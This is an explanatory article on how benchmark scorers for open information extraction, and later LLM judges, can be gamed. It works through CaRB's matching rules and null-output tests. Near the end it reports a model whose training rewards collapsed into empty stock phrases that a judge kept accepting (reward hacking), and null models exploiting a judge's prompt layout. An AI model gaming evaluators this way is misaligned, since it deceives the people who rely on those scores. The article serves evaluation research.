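# Gaming of benchmark scoring functions, and how fact-level and human evaluation reveal it

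## What a benchmark scorer does and what it means to be tuned to one

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing computer systems. In language processing, it usually consists of texts, reference answers, and a program called the scorer (or scoring function), which compares a system's outputs with the reference answers and returns a number. This number substitutes for human judgement of how good the outputs are. Developers train and choose their systems with this number in mind, so a system can come to fit the scorer's peculiarities and gain points without doing the task any better. Researchers call this gaming the benchmark, though it is often unintentional.

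*CompactIE* (Fatahi Bayat, Bhutani and Jagadish, 2022), for example, compared several programs for open information extraction (OpenIE), the task of listing the facts that a sentence states. These programs, called extractors, write each fact as a triple of the form (subject; relation; object). On CaRB, a widely used OpenIE benchmark, Multi2OIE scored 46.3 out of 100 and OpenIE6 scored 44.4. Two graduate students also checked the output for 100 sentences by hand, without knowing which extractor had produced each triple. They accepted 151 triples from Multi2OIE and 210 from OpenIE6, about 39% more.

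The comparison is rough because the scores come from CaRB's test sentences, the hand counts come from its validation sentences, and two correct triples may repeat one fact in different words. Fatahi Bayat and her co-authors also removed some of the longer reference answers before scoring. This removal matters little, because the two systems' scores are even closer on the full test set. *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists 52.3 for Multi2OIE and 52.7 for OpenIE6.

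### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has four parts. The inputs are the texts that every system must process. The gold set holds the reference answers treated as correct. The matching rule determines whether, or how closely, an output agrees with a gold answer, and the aggregation step combines these results into one score for the system. In CaRB (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019), the inputs are 1,282 sentences and the gold set consists of triples that trained crowd workers wrote. The matching rule gives partial credit for shared words, and the aggregation step averages the credit over triples.

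Any of these can make a score misleading. If the inputs are all news and encyclopaedia sentences, the score measures performance on little else. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which extractors did much worse on scientific and medical text. If the gold set omits a correct answer, a system may lose points for finding it.

The matching rule can change which extractor scores higher. Zhou and colleagues collected published scores for two extractors, ClausIE and IMoJIE, on the same CaRB sentences and gold set under different matching rules. Under a rule from an older benchmark, ClausIE led by 61.0 to 56.8. Under CaRB's own rule, IMoJIE led by 53.3 to 45.0. Under a stricter rule that lets each output count towards only one gold answer, the two were nearly level, at 41.2 for IMoJIE and 40.2 for ClausIE. Someone who reads only that "IMoJIE beats ClausIE on CaRB" cannot tell how much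 of the result is due to the extractors and how much to CaRB's matching rule.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most OpenIE benchmarks report the same three figures. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of the gold facts that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Write TP (true positives) for correct outputs, FP (false positives) for wrong outputs and FN (false negatives) for gold facts that the system missed. If each correct output is a different gold fact, then:

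- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a gold set lists ten facts. System A outputs five triples, all correct. Its precision is 5/5 = 1.00, its recall is 5/10 = 0.50, and its F1 is 0.67. System B outputs fourteen triples, eight of them correct. Its precision is 8/14 = 0.57, its recall is 8/10 = 0.80, and its F1 is also 0.67. System B found three more facts than System A but also output six false statements. Which system is better depends on the use. For a database that nobody will check, System A is probably the better choice.

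F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by doing well on only one. With precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. If a matching rule gives partial credit, as CaRB's does, precision and recall are averages of fractions instead of counts of hits, but F1 is calculated from them in the same way.

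So two systems can have equal F1 while one of them states more correct facts, even if nothing is wrong with the scorer. The hand check suggests that the opening example is not such a case. The students accepted 78.6% of Multi2OIE's triples and 78.0% of OpenIE6's. At nearly equal precision, OpenIE6's extra correct facts should have given it higher recall and therefore a higher F1.

*BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found 1,350 facts in 300 of CaRB's sentences, or 4.5 per sentence. At that rate, the 100 hand-checked sentences would contain 450 facts. If every accepted triple stated a different fact, OpenIE6 would have an F1 of roughly 58 and Multi2OIE roughly 47. Removing repeated facts would shrink this gap by an unknown amount. CaRB's scorer, however, rates the two systems about equal or puts Multi2OIE slightly ahead.

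Measuring recall requires a gold set. *WiRe57* (Léchelle, Gotti and Langlais, 2018) recounts that before OpenIE had standard benchmarks, developers pooled the output of several systems, labelled a sample by hand, and reported precision and yield, the number of correct outputs. They could not report recall because nobody had listed the facts that all the systems missed. The labels were also unreliable. In one earlier evaluation, the annotator accepted (its; has; parent), from a sentence about a company and its parent firm, but rejected (his; has; coming trip), from a sentence about a man's planned visit to Britain. Scoring with a gold set and a program treats every system alike and takes almost no effort to repeat, which is why researchers put up with scorers they know to be imperfect.

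### Open information extraction

OpenIE systems work without a fixed list of relations. From the sentence "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer", an extractor should produce (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine) and (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer). Closed extraction looks only for relations on a predefined list, such as a person's birthplace. The open approach doesn't require anyone to write that list, but the relations it extracts come in many different wordings. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) names clustering and linking to standard relations as the extra steps this requires.

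People use the triples to build knowledge graphs (networks of entities and the relations between them), answer questions and summarise documents. Language models now do much of the extraction; *SocraticKG* (2026) describes a move from conventional OpenIE to language models that produce triples directly. In the system described in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracts triples from every passage in a collection and joins them into a graph. A search algorithm then uses the graph to find passages relevant to a question.

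The extractors in most of the benchmark literature are older and fall into two families. Rule-based systems such as ReVerb, ClausIE and MinIE apply hand-written rules to the grammar of the sentence. They need no training examples, but according to *Rules still work for Open Information Extraction* (2024) they inherit the grammatical parser's mistakes and can fail on unusual phrasing. Neural systems such as IMoJIE, OpenIE6 and Multi2OIE learn from examples, either to label the words of the sentence as subject, relation or object or to generate the triples word by word. Hand-made examples are scarce, so developers mostly train these systems on the output of earlier extractors, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the quality of that output limits what the newer systems can learn. Neural extractors also tend to copy long stretches of the sentence. *BenchIEFL* (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024) reports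 an average of 13.4 words per triple for IMoJIE and 7.5 for ReVerb.

OpenIE is hard to score because one fact has many acceptable wordings. (Einstein; was born in; Ulm) and (Ulm; is the birthplace of; Einstein) say the same thing but share almost no relation words. Even from a single sentence, an extractor may keep or drop an article, move a preposition from the object into the relation, or shorten a long object. For one sentence about a senator who is confident of having the votes to block a measure, Gashteovski and colleagues list 46 acceptable triples, while CaRB's gold set has one. A scorer that required an exact match with that triple would reject nearly every correct answer. Partial credit for shared words is a sensible fix, but it also gives credit to wrong triples that happen to contain the right words.

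OpenIE benchmarks have largely been attempts to deal with this. OIE2016, the first large one, has 3,200 sentences and 10,359 triples derived automatically from an existing dataset of questions and answers about verbs. WiRe57 (2018) has only 57 sentences, but experts annotated them by hand with 343 facts. CaRB (2019) kept sentences from OIE2016 and replaced the automatic triples with ones written by crowd workers. BenchIE (2021) took 300 of CaRB's sentences, listed every acceptable wording of each fact, and gave credit only for exact matches. BenchIE-FL (2024) re-annotates those 300 sentences to correct errors and omissions, and slightly loosens the exact-match requirement.

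These benchmarks rank the same extractors differently, and the differences matter to people who use the output. Lamarche and Langlais ran up to seven extractors on two question-answering tasks and one task of filling a knowledge base, then checked how each benchmark's scores correlated with success on the tasks. CaRB's scores correlated negatively with all three, at −0.65, −0.58 and −0.38. The exact values deserve little weight, because seven systems are very few for a correlation and Lamarche and Langlais were presenting a rival benchmark. Still, a measure of quality should correlate positively with success on the tasks.

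### Being tuned to a scorer

A system is tuned to a scorer if its developers trained, selected or adjusted it in a way that raises its score on that scorer, whether or not they meant to. Nearly every published system is tuned to some scorer. If the score tracked quality perfectly, tuning would always improve the system, so tuning does harm only where the score and quality diverge.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which goes back to a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. His own version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. CaRB relies on the regularity that extractors whose triples share many words with the gold triples also tend to find the facts. That may well hold among extractors built without CaRB in mind, but it need not hold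 among those selected for their high overlap.

A benchmark scorer fails most crudely when someone studies it and deliberately produces outputs that earn points without attempting the task. Léchelle and colleagues did this to OIE2016 with a 25-line script that outscored genuine extractors. They did it to expose the weakness, and they published it.

Unintended drift is much more common and harder to see, because each step is normal good practice. *DiffIE* (Fedorov and Malykh, 2026) describes a recent extractor that draws 512 candidate triples per sentence, groups the near-duplicates and returns the four largest groups. Fedorov and Malykh used CaRB's development sentences to choose those numbers and the similarity threshold for grouping. The grouping measures similarity with the same word-overlap formula as CaRB's matcher. They also chose the training set, from several candidates, that scored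 best on those sentences under the stricter, one-to-one version of CaRB's rule. The paper discloses all of these choices, which are proper.

Nor does it mean that the improvement is false. DiffIE set a new best F1 on the one-to-one version of CaRB, 51.9 against 51.5. On BenchIE, where shared words alone earn nothing, it reached 34.3, eight points above the best earlier neural system in the comparison and level with the rule-based ClausIE at 34.0. On WiRe57 it scored 36.1 and fell behind OpenIE6 at 40.0, which Fedorov and Malykh put down to training data whose style suits CaRB and not WiRe57. Part of the gain carried over to scorers for which nobody had adjusted the system, and part did not. (BenchIE is not a wholly independent check, since its sentences come from CaRB.)

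It is less certain how far drift explains the good CaRB scores of neural extractors in general. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues state as fact that developers tuned these systems to CaRB's scoring function. Gashteovski and colleagues write more cautiously that the systems "seem to overfit" to it. They infer this from the pattern of scores and from the similarity between the training data and CaRB's gold triples. Lamarche and Langlais, however, cite a 2023 comparison in which optimising the extractors made no significant difference to their performance.

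Gaming a scoring function includes drift and exploitation but not contamination, in which a system has seen the test sentences or their gold answers during training and can partly reproduce them. People often confuse the three because each inflates the score. New test sentences remedy contamination, which is a fault in the data, but they don't help when a system is tuned to a scorer, because the same matching rule will give the new outputs the same undeserved credit. Exposing that tuning requires scoring the same outputs with a different measure.

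## Reading a scoring function to find what it rewards

A scoring function is usually a short program, so anyone can apply it to a few outputs by hand. The most useful test cases are outputs that a person can easily rank. If the program ranks them differently, or scores them nearly alike, a system can gain points without improving. The matching rules of OIE2016, WiRe57 and CaRB differ in only a few choices, and two short sentences containing the word "and" are enough to show their effects.

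### CaRB's scorer, step by step

For each sentence, the scorer that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote for CaRB builds a table with one row per gold triple and one column per output triple. Each cell compares one gold triple with one output triple, slot by slot: subject words with subject words, relation words with relation words, object words with object words. If a triple has further arguments, such as a time or a place, the scorer appends them to the object. It then calculates two numbers for the pair:

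- pair precision = shared words / words in the output triple
- pair recall = shared words / words in the gold triple

If the two relations have no word in common, precision and recall are both zero. Suppose the gold triple is (Einstein; was born in; Ulm). The output (He; was born in; Ulm) shares four of the five words and gets 0.8 for both, although it doesn't identify who was born. The correct paraphrase (Ulm; is the birthplace of; Einstein) gets zero for both.

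The scorer then uses the table in two ways. For precision, it finds the best-matching pair, sets both triples aside, and repeats this with the remaining triples until no pairs are left. An unmatched output triple scores zero, and the system's precision is the average score of its output triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose this one-to-one matching to penalise systems that output several near-copies of the same fact.

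For recall, the scorer takes the highest pair recall in each row and averages over the rows. Output triples stay available after they are matched, so one can be the best match for several gold triples (many-to-one matching). Bhardwaj and colleagues chose this to avoid heavily penalizing a system that packs two facts into one triple, since that triple still contains more information than one that leaves a fact out.

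The choice of confidence threshold also affects the published figures. Most extractors attach a confidence value to each triple, and the scorer repeats the calculation at different thresholds. Bhardwaj and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 at the threshold where F1 is highest, so each system's threshold is chosen using the gold answers. An extractor with uninformative confidence values gains little from this. Stanford's extractor, for example, gave the maximum confidence to 94% of its triples in the original OIE2016 comparison.

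### The same choices in OIE2016 and WiRe57

OIE2016 has two matching rules, one in the paper and one in the code. In *Creating a Large Benchmark for Open Information Extraction*, Stanovsky and Dagan (2016) counted an output as correct if each of its parts had the same grammatical head as the corresponding part of the gold triple. The head is the word on which the rest of a phrase depends, such as "apple" in "an apple". In the notes to their code, they say they later made the evaluation "slightly" more lenient. Léchelle and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues both report that the code counts shared words and accepts a match above a threshold, which Léchelle and colleagues give as half. The code gives no partial credit.

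The code also joins the three slots into one string before counting matched words, so it ignores which slot a word is in. For the sentence "I ate an apple", the scrambled triple (ate; an apple; I) gets full marks from OIE2016 and zero from CaRB. Bhardwaj and colleagues found two further faults. If an output repeats a word, each repeat can match the same gold word, which inflates the count. The code goes through the gold triples in arbitrary order, and once it has matched one to an output, it keeps that match even if a better one exists.

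The literature doesn't make clear which words the threshold applies to, so finding out requires reading the code. Léchelle and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues both describe the threshold as a share of the output's words. But both also report that the scorer doesn't penalise overlong outputs, and a threshold on the output's words would penalise them. A threshold on the share of gold words would fit the reported behaviour better.

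Zhou and colleagues list an F1 of 62 for the extractor RnnOIE under the word-overlap rule and 20.4 under the grammatical-head rule. The matching rule may not account for the whole gap, because *Improving Open Information Extraction via Iterative Rank-Aware Learning* (2019), one of the two papers they cite for the stricter rule, also removed some noisy gold triples. According to Stanovsky and Dagan's notes, the change did not alter the order of the systems they had tested, but scores from the two versions cannot be compared. The confusion persisted in 2024, when Lamarche and Langlais described OIE2016's rule as agreement of grammatical heads.

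WiRe57's scorer is closer to CaRB's, which Bhardwaj and colleagues modelled on it. It compares triples slot by slot and gives partial credit, but only if the two triples share at least one word in each of the subject, relation and object. The output (He; was born in; Ulm) therefore scores zero. The scorer pairs triples one-to-one, starting with the highest-F1 pair, and uses the same pairs for precision and recall.

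WiRe57 also adds up words across all triples, while CaRB averages the triples' scores. Suppose a system outputs a four-word triple that is correct and a twenty-word triple in which ten words match. CaRB's precision is the average of 1.0 and 0.5, which is 0.75. WiRe57's precision is 14 matched words out of 24, or 0.58. Long triples therefore count for more in WiRe57, so padding them lowers a system's precision more.

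| Choice | OIE2016 (code) | WiRe57 | CaRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words compared | Across the whole triple | Slot by slot | Slot by slot |
| Minimum for a match | Over half the words | One word in each main slot | One word in the relation |
| Credit for a match | Full | Share of words | Share of words |
| Matching for precision | One-to-one | One-to-one | One-to-one |
| Matching for recall | One-to-one | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
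| Unit in the total | Triples | Words | Triples |

CaRB did correct at least one ranking. OIE2016 placed the extractor PropS above ClausIE, and CaRB reversed the order, with F1 scores of 31.9 for PropS and 45.0 for ClausIE. Bhardwaj and colleagues then showed both systems' output for 100 sentences to crowd workers, four per sentence. The workers preferred ClausIE on 69 sentences and PropS on 15, with 16 ties. This is good evidence about those two systems, but CaRB had changed both the gold set and the scorer, so we can't tell which change mattered. The workers had also trained on CaRB's annotation guidelines.

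### Two facts in one triple

For "I ate an apple and an orange", CaRB's gold set would have two triples, (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate; an orange), each four words long. An extractor that splits conjunctions outputs both and scores 1.0 on every measure.

An extractor that doesn't split the conjunction outputs (I; ate; an apple and an orange), which has seven words. Four of them match whichever gold triple the scorer pairs it with, so precision is 4/7, or 0.57. The output also contains all four words of both the apple triple and the orange triple, so both rows of the table get a recall of 1.0, and overall recall is 1.0. F1 is 0.727.

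An extractor that outputs only (I; ate; an apple) and misses the orange has a precision of 1.0. It gets full recall for the apple triple and 3/4 for the orange triple, because "I", "ate" and "an" match. Overall recall is 0.875 and F1 is 93.3. In this example, CaRB deducts less than seven points of F1 for leaving out one of the two facts, but 27 for stating both in one triple.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used this example to defend many-to-one recall. Under one-to-one matching, both extractors get a recall of 0.5, so the one that includes "orange" gets no credit for it. CaRB's rule gives the unsplit triple more recall than the apple triple alone, but also as much as the two correct triples, so splitting can't raise recall. This is odd because the crowd workers were told to write separate triples for conjunctions whenever possible.

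Only precision can still reward splitting, and the reward shrinks as triples get longer. In the apple sentence, three of the unsplit triple's seven words are surplus. The proportion is often smaller in real extractions. *DetIE* (Vasilkovsky, Alekseev and colleagues, 2022) shows its extractor's output for a CaRB sentence about the football club Hapoel Lod, which "played in the top division during the 1960s and 1980s" and won a cup in 1984. The gold set has one triple for the 1960s, one for the 1980s and one for the cup. The extractor found the cup triple and put both decades into one triple, (Hapoel Lod; played; in the top division during the 1960s and 1980s).

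I applied CaRB's rules by hand, counting every word. The two-decade triple shares nine of its twelve words with either gold triple. Apart from "and 1980s", the only word that doesn't match is "in", which the gold triples put in the relation. The triple's pair precision is 0.75, and its recall is 0.9 for each decade. With the perfect cup triple included, F1 for the sentence is 90.3. Splitting the decades correctly would have raised F1 by three points, to 93.3. Under one-to-one recall, the same split would have raised it by about twenty points, from 73.5 to 93.3.

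### One fact wrongly cut in two

An extractor should not split every conjunction. "Talks resumed between USA and China" states one fact, and its six-word gold triple is (Talks; resumed; between USA and China). Splitting at "and" produces (Talks; resumed; between USA) and (Talks; resumed; between China), neither of which makes sense.

Each half has four words, all of which appear in the gold triple. For precision, the scorer matches one half with the gold triple and gives it 1.0. The other half has no gold triple left to match and gets zero, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 4/6, or 0.67, and F1 is 57.1. An extractor that doesn't split the sentence scores 100.

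The penalty on precision doesn't shrink with length. If an extractor wrongly splits a triple in two, one half goes unmatched, so precision for that fact can't exceed 0.5 unless that half happens to match another gold triple. A wrong split therefore lowers the score a lot at any length, whereas failing to split a long triple lowers it only slightly, so an extractor does well under CaRB by never splitting.

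*OpenIE6* (Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues, 2020) defined a variant called CaRB(1-1) to isolate the effect of the recall rule. It differs from CaRB only in using one-to-one matching for recall as well as precision. In the apple sentence, the unsplit triple can now count towards only one of the two gold triples, so its recall falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Its precision stays at 57.1%, and its F1 is 53.3.

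The paper instead prints precision 53.5, recall 50.0 and F1 57.1 for this case. These figures can't be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. Precision must also equal CaRB's 57.1, since the variant changes only recall. With the corrected figure, CaRB(1-1) scores a system that wrongly splits the talks sentence almost four points higher than one that fails to split the apple sentence, which contradicts Kolluru and colleagues' conclusion that the two score equally.

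The table gives F1 for each case under all four rules. The figures for WiRe57 and OIE2016 follow from the rules as described above.

| Output | CaRB | CaRB(1-1) | WiRe57 | OIE2016 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and orange in one triple | 72.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Apple triple only | 93.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Talks wrongly split in two | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 66.7 |

Most readers would probably rank the split talks triples last of the three outputs, because they are incoherent, while the unsplit apple triple is true but clumsy. Only CaRB does so. CaRB(1-1) and WiRe57 rank the unsplit apple triple last, and OIE2016 doesn't distinguish between the three. One-to-one recall therefore fixes CaRB's weak reward for splitting but penalises wrong splits too lightly by comparison. Kolluru and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the right penalty as an open question. Lamarche and Langlais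 later chose a cut-off for BenchIE-FL, which accepts an output that merges two facts but rejects one that merges three or more.

No matching rule can reward splitting conjunctions if the gold set leaves them whole. OIE2016 and WiRe57 split them, as CaRB does, but Re-OIE2016, a manual re-annotation of OIE2016, does not. *Span Model for Open Information Extraction on Accurate Corpus* (2019) explains that most existing systems, including the one it introduces, don't split conjunctions, and that OIE2016 contained many wrong splits. A gold set of this kind treats a limitation of the extractors as the correct answer, so an extractor that correctly separates the apple from the orange gets an F1 of 53.3 under both CaRB and CaRB(1-1).

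### One change to a system, four scorers

Kolluru and colleagues ran into the problem while building OpenIE6, which consists of an extractor called CIGL-OIE and a conjunction analyser. The analyser splits a sentence at its conjunctions into several simpler sentences. CIGL-OIE then processes each one, and the system merges the results and removes duplicates. To avoid mistakes like the one in the talks sentence, the system uses simple rules such as not splitting after "between".

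They scored CIGL-OIE with and without the analyser on CaRB's 641 test sentences, using different scoring functions but the same gold set. OIE16-C and Wire57-C are their names for the OIE2016 and WiRe57 scoring functions applied to CaRB's gold triples. Vasilkovsky and colleagues later added the same analyser to their extractor, DetIE, which works quite differently. The table gives F1 before and after adding the analyser.

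| Extractor | CaRB | CaRB(1-1) | OIE16-C | Wire57-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGL-OIE, then with the analyser (OpenIE6) | 54.0 → 52.7 | 42.8 → 46.4 | 59.2 → 65.6 | 36.8 → 40.0 |
| DetIE, then with the analyser | 52.1 → 47.3 | 40.1 → 43.1 | 56.0 → 67.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 |

(The text of the OpenIE6 paper puts the fall under CaRB at 1.5 points, but its own table gives 1.3. Zhou and colleagues' survey lists 41.0 for OpenIE6 on CaRB(1-1), which is close to the original paper's figure for an earlier version of the extractor and hides the gain.)

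For both extractors, the analyser lowered the CaRB score and raised the other three. The same happened with OpenIE6 on CaRB's validation sentences and with a second version of DetIE trained on different data. Comparing CaRB with CaRB(1-1) is most informative because the two differ only in how they match for recall. For OpenIE6, the analyser lowered the CaRB score by 1.3 points but raised the CaRB(1-1) score by 3.6. Many-to-one recall is therefore very likely the main reason the CaRB scores fell, as Kolluru and colleagues concluded.

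Whether a paper can report a record also depends on the scoring function. Vasilkovsky and colleagues report a record of 67.7 for DetIE with the analyser on CaRB's data, using the OIE2016 scoring function. Under CaRB's own scoring function, the same system scores 47.3 and ranks below nine of the twelve earlier systems in their comparison.

One-to-one scorers are lenient towards wrong splits, but tests by Kolluru and colleagues with other analysers suggest that these scorers don't reward all splitting. They replaced their analyser with an older one that finds conjunction boundaries less accurately (its F1 on a standard test of that task was 75.5, against 87.8 for theirs). With the older analyser, CIGL-OIE's Wire57-C score fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5. So in this case at least, the quality of the splits determined whether the score rose or fell slightly.

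Because the scoring functions gave conflicting results, Kolluru and colleagues used human evaluation. Two of them labelled the triples that CIGL-OIE and OpenIE6 produced for 100 sentences with conjunctions, without knowing which system had produced each one. They accepted a triple if its arguments were well formed and the sentence implied it. CIGL-OIE produced 131 correct triples out of 174, while OpenIE6 produced 222 out of 291, about 1.7 times as many correct triples.

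The paper reports a precision of 77.9% for CIGL-OIE and 78.8% for OpenIE6, but the counts give 75.3% (131/174) and 76.3% (222/291). No whole number of correct triples out of 174 gives 77.9%, so the reported percentages must have come from another calculation or different totals. OpenIE6 is about one point ahead either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

The precision figures are stronger evidence than the yield. By the judges' criteria, (I; ate; an apple and an orange) is presumably one correct triple. Splitting it produces two correct triples without adding information, so the number of correct triples would rise even if OpenIE6 had found nothing new. The judges did establish that the splits were mostly right, because precision would have fallen if the analyser had often cut sentences like the one about the talks, and it didn't. OpenIE6 is clearly better than CIGL-OIE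 for someone who wants each fact as a separate database entry, which is also what CaRB's guidelines ask for, but a developer who looked only at CaRB's F1 would have removed the analyser.

The sample limits the result somewhat because Kolluru and colleagues used the analyser's predictions to select sentences with conjunctions. It leaves out conjunctive sentences in which the analyser found no conjunction, as well as sentences without conjunctions, where the analyser should make no difference.

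Conjunctions probably also explain part of the disagreement between CaRB and the graduate students who compared OpenIE6 with Multi2OIE. Kolluru and colleagues note that Multi2OIE can't handle conjunctions in arguments. CaRB would give Multi2OIE's unsplit triples nearly full recall. A person counting correct triples would count each unsplit triple once, but would count two or more where OpenIE6 had split it. Some of OpenIE6's 39% lead in accepted triples may therefore come from splitting the same information into more triples.

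### Questions to ask of a scorer

Most of these questions need only the code, a pencil and two or three invented outputs.

- Does the code apply the rule that the paper describes, and did everyone in the comparison use the same version?
- How much credit does a wrong output get for sharing common words with a gold answer, and how much does a correct paraphrase lose?
- Can one output count towards several gold answers, and is the rule the same for precision and recall?
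- Which costs more: leaving a fact out, merging it with another, or cutting it in two? Would a user of the output agree?
- Does the gold set follow the convention that the scorer is supposed to reward?
- Does the total give equal weight to words, answers or sentences, and who chose the confidence threshold, on which data?
- Do the printed numbers fit together? F1 must lie between precision and recall, and a percentage must correspond to a possible count.

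## Testing a scorer with outputs that should fail

Working through invented sentences by hand shows how a scorer handles partly right outputs. It is often quicker to give the scorer plainly worthless outputs and check their scores. This needs no human judges, because everyone agrees beforehand what the scores should be.

A null output, such as an empty file or the same sentence every time, ignores the input and should score zero. A crude baseline uses the input but isn't a serious attempt at the task. It should score very low, though not always zero, because it will sometimes be right by luck.

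### Two worthless extractors

Léchelle and colleagues wrote Munchkin, a 25-line script for OIE2016. It takes the first word of a sentence as the subject, the second as the relation and everything else as the object. It then outputs the sentence repeatedly, each time making the relation one word longer and lowering the confidence value. For "Anna Berg founded the company and Ben sold it", the first two outputs are (Anna; Berg; founded the company and Ben sold it) and (Anna; Berg founded; the company and Ben sold it).

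The gold triples for this sentence would be (Anna Berg; founded; the company) and (Ben; sold; it). Both of Munchkin's outputs contain every word of both gold triples. Because the OIE2016 code ignores slots and length, it would match one output to each gold triple and give Munchkin perfect precision and recall. On the real benchmark, Munchkin scored well above the genuine extractors. Its falling confidence values probably help, because OIE2016 has about three gold triples per sentence, so only the first few outputs can be matched, and a confidence threshold removes the rest.

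Munchkin's success also suggests that the OIE2016 code applies its threshold to the share of gold words matched. If more than half of the output's words had to match instead, a nine-word output could never match a three-word gold triple.

CaRB compares triples slot by slot, so an output whose relation is "Berg" scores zero. But Gashteovski and colleagues found a different worthless extractor that scores well on CaRB. Their naive baseline finds each verb with a standard grammatical tagger and uses it as the relation, with everything before it as the subject and everything after it as the object. The example sentence yields (Anna Berg; founded; the company and Ben sold it) and (Anna Berg founded the company and Ben; sold; it). Every gold word is in the right slot of one of the outputs, so CaRB's recall is 1.0. Precision is the average of 5/9 and 3/9, or 0.44, and F1 is 0.62.

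Gashteovski and colleagues scored the baseline and six real extractors on CaRB and BenchIE, which credits an extraction only if it exactly matches a listed wording of a fact.

| Extractor | CaRB precision | CaRB recall | CaRB F1 | BenchIE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Stanford | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| MinIE | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| RnnOIE | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
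| ClausIE | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Multi2OIE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

(Some of these CaRB scores are higher than those in other comparisons, probably because Gashteovski and colleagues removed gold triples containing words that are not in the sentence.)

The baseline has the highest CaRB recall in the table, and its F1 is well above that of Stanford's extractor. It deserves some credit because it gets very simple sentences right, such as "I ate an apple", but its BenchIE score of 0.03 suggests that it deserves very little.

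The baseline also shows that CaRB's fault lies mainly in how it measures recall, since the baseline's precision is lower than that of five of the six real extractors, as it should be. Extractors that produce long triples gain most from this fault. RnnOIE's triples average 16 words and Stanford's average 7.7. RnnOIE's F1 is more than double Stanford's on CaRB, but their F1 scores are level on BenchIE.

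### Judges that accept empty answers

Many benchmarks now use a language model, called a judge, to grade an answer or compare it with another. A judge doesn't count shared words, so testing it requires different null outputs.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three benchmarks with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the system wins. Fixed texts that merely recommended themselves to the judge won less than 1%. A text that exploited the layout of the judge's prompt won 76.8%, and an automatic search for a better opening to that text raised the figure to 86.5%. The best verified real system at the time scored 57.5%. The improved text also scored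 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, above the best real systems on both.

These AlpacaEval figures include an adjustment for judges' preference for long answers. Without it, the best null model's win rate was 76.9%. The model's text was short, so the adjustment raised the score of an output that should have failed.

Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped, because Zheng and colleagues ran their search on public instructions from another dataset. They also tried publishing only reworded versions of the judge's prompt and filtering out improbable strings of words, but neither defence worked reliably.

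The result that matters for ordinary benchmark use is the one below 1%, and the GPT-4 judge passed by that measure. The 86.5% applies to deliberate cheating, since no developer would arrive at such a text by honest tuning. However, trial-and-error training can find a judge's weak spots without anyone intending it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge rewarded a language model for each answer that agreed with a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to stock opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to no solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

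Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses without content: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening words or phrases. The judges received a question, the correct answer and the response, and had to mark the response correct or incorrect. For some of the judges, the table shows how often they wrongly marked these responses correct, averaged over five question sets, and the highest rate for any one response on any one set. The last column gives each judge's agreement with humans on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

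| Judge | Average wrongly accepted | Worst case | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

These models are older, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison between the columns should stay useful for longer. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with humans but accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The human comparison used answers that a language model had produced normally, so it was unlikely to reveal this fault. A good agreement study therefore can't replace a null test.

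How often a judge accepts such outputs also depends on the question set. Claude 4 never accepted a blank space on general questions but accepted it 57.7% of the time on school competition mathematics, so a judge that passes on one benchmark needs to be tested again on the next.

For judges that compare two answers, the simplest null test is to show the same answer twice, which should produce a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs in which both answers were empty or blank. Pooling all 120 pairs gives a failure rate of 67%, which obscures the difference between the two cases.

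The judge's 40 correct ties on identical answers did not reveal its position bias. The same judge also compared 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, seeing each pair in both orders. In 58 of these pairs, it chose the answer in the same position both times, regardless of content.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent benchmark gives a language model a job, such as changing a customer's booking, and lets it act through software tools. The scorer often checks the final state of a database or a set of files. The obvious null output comes from an agent that does nothing.

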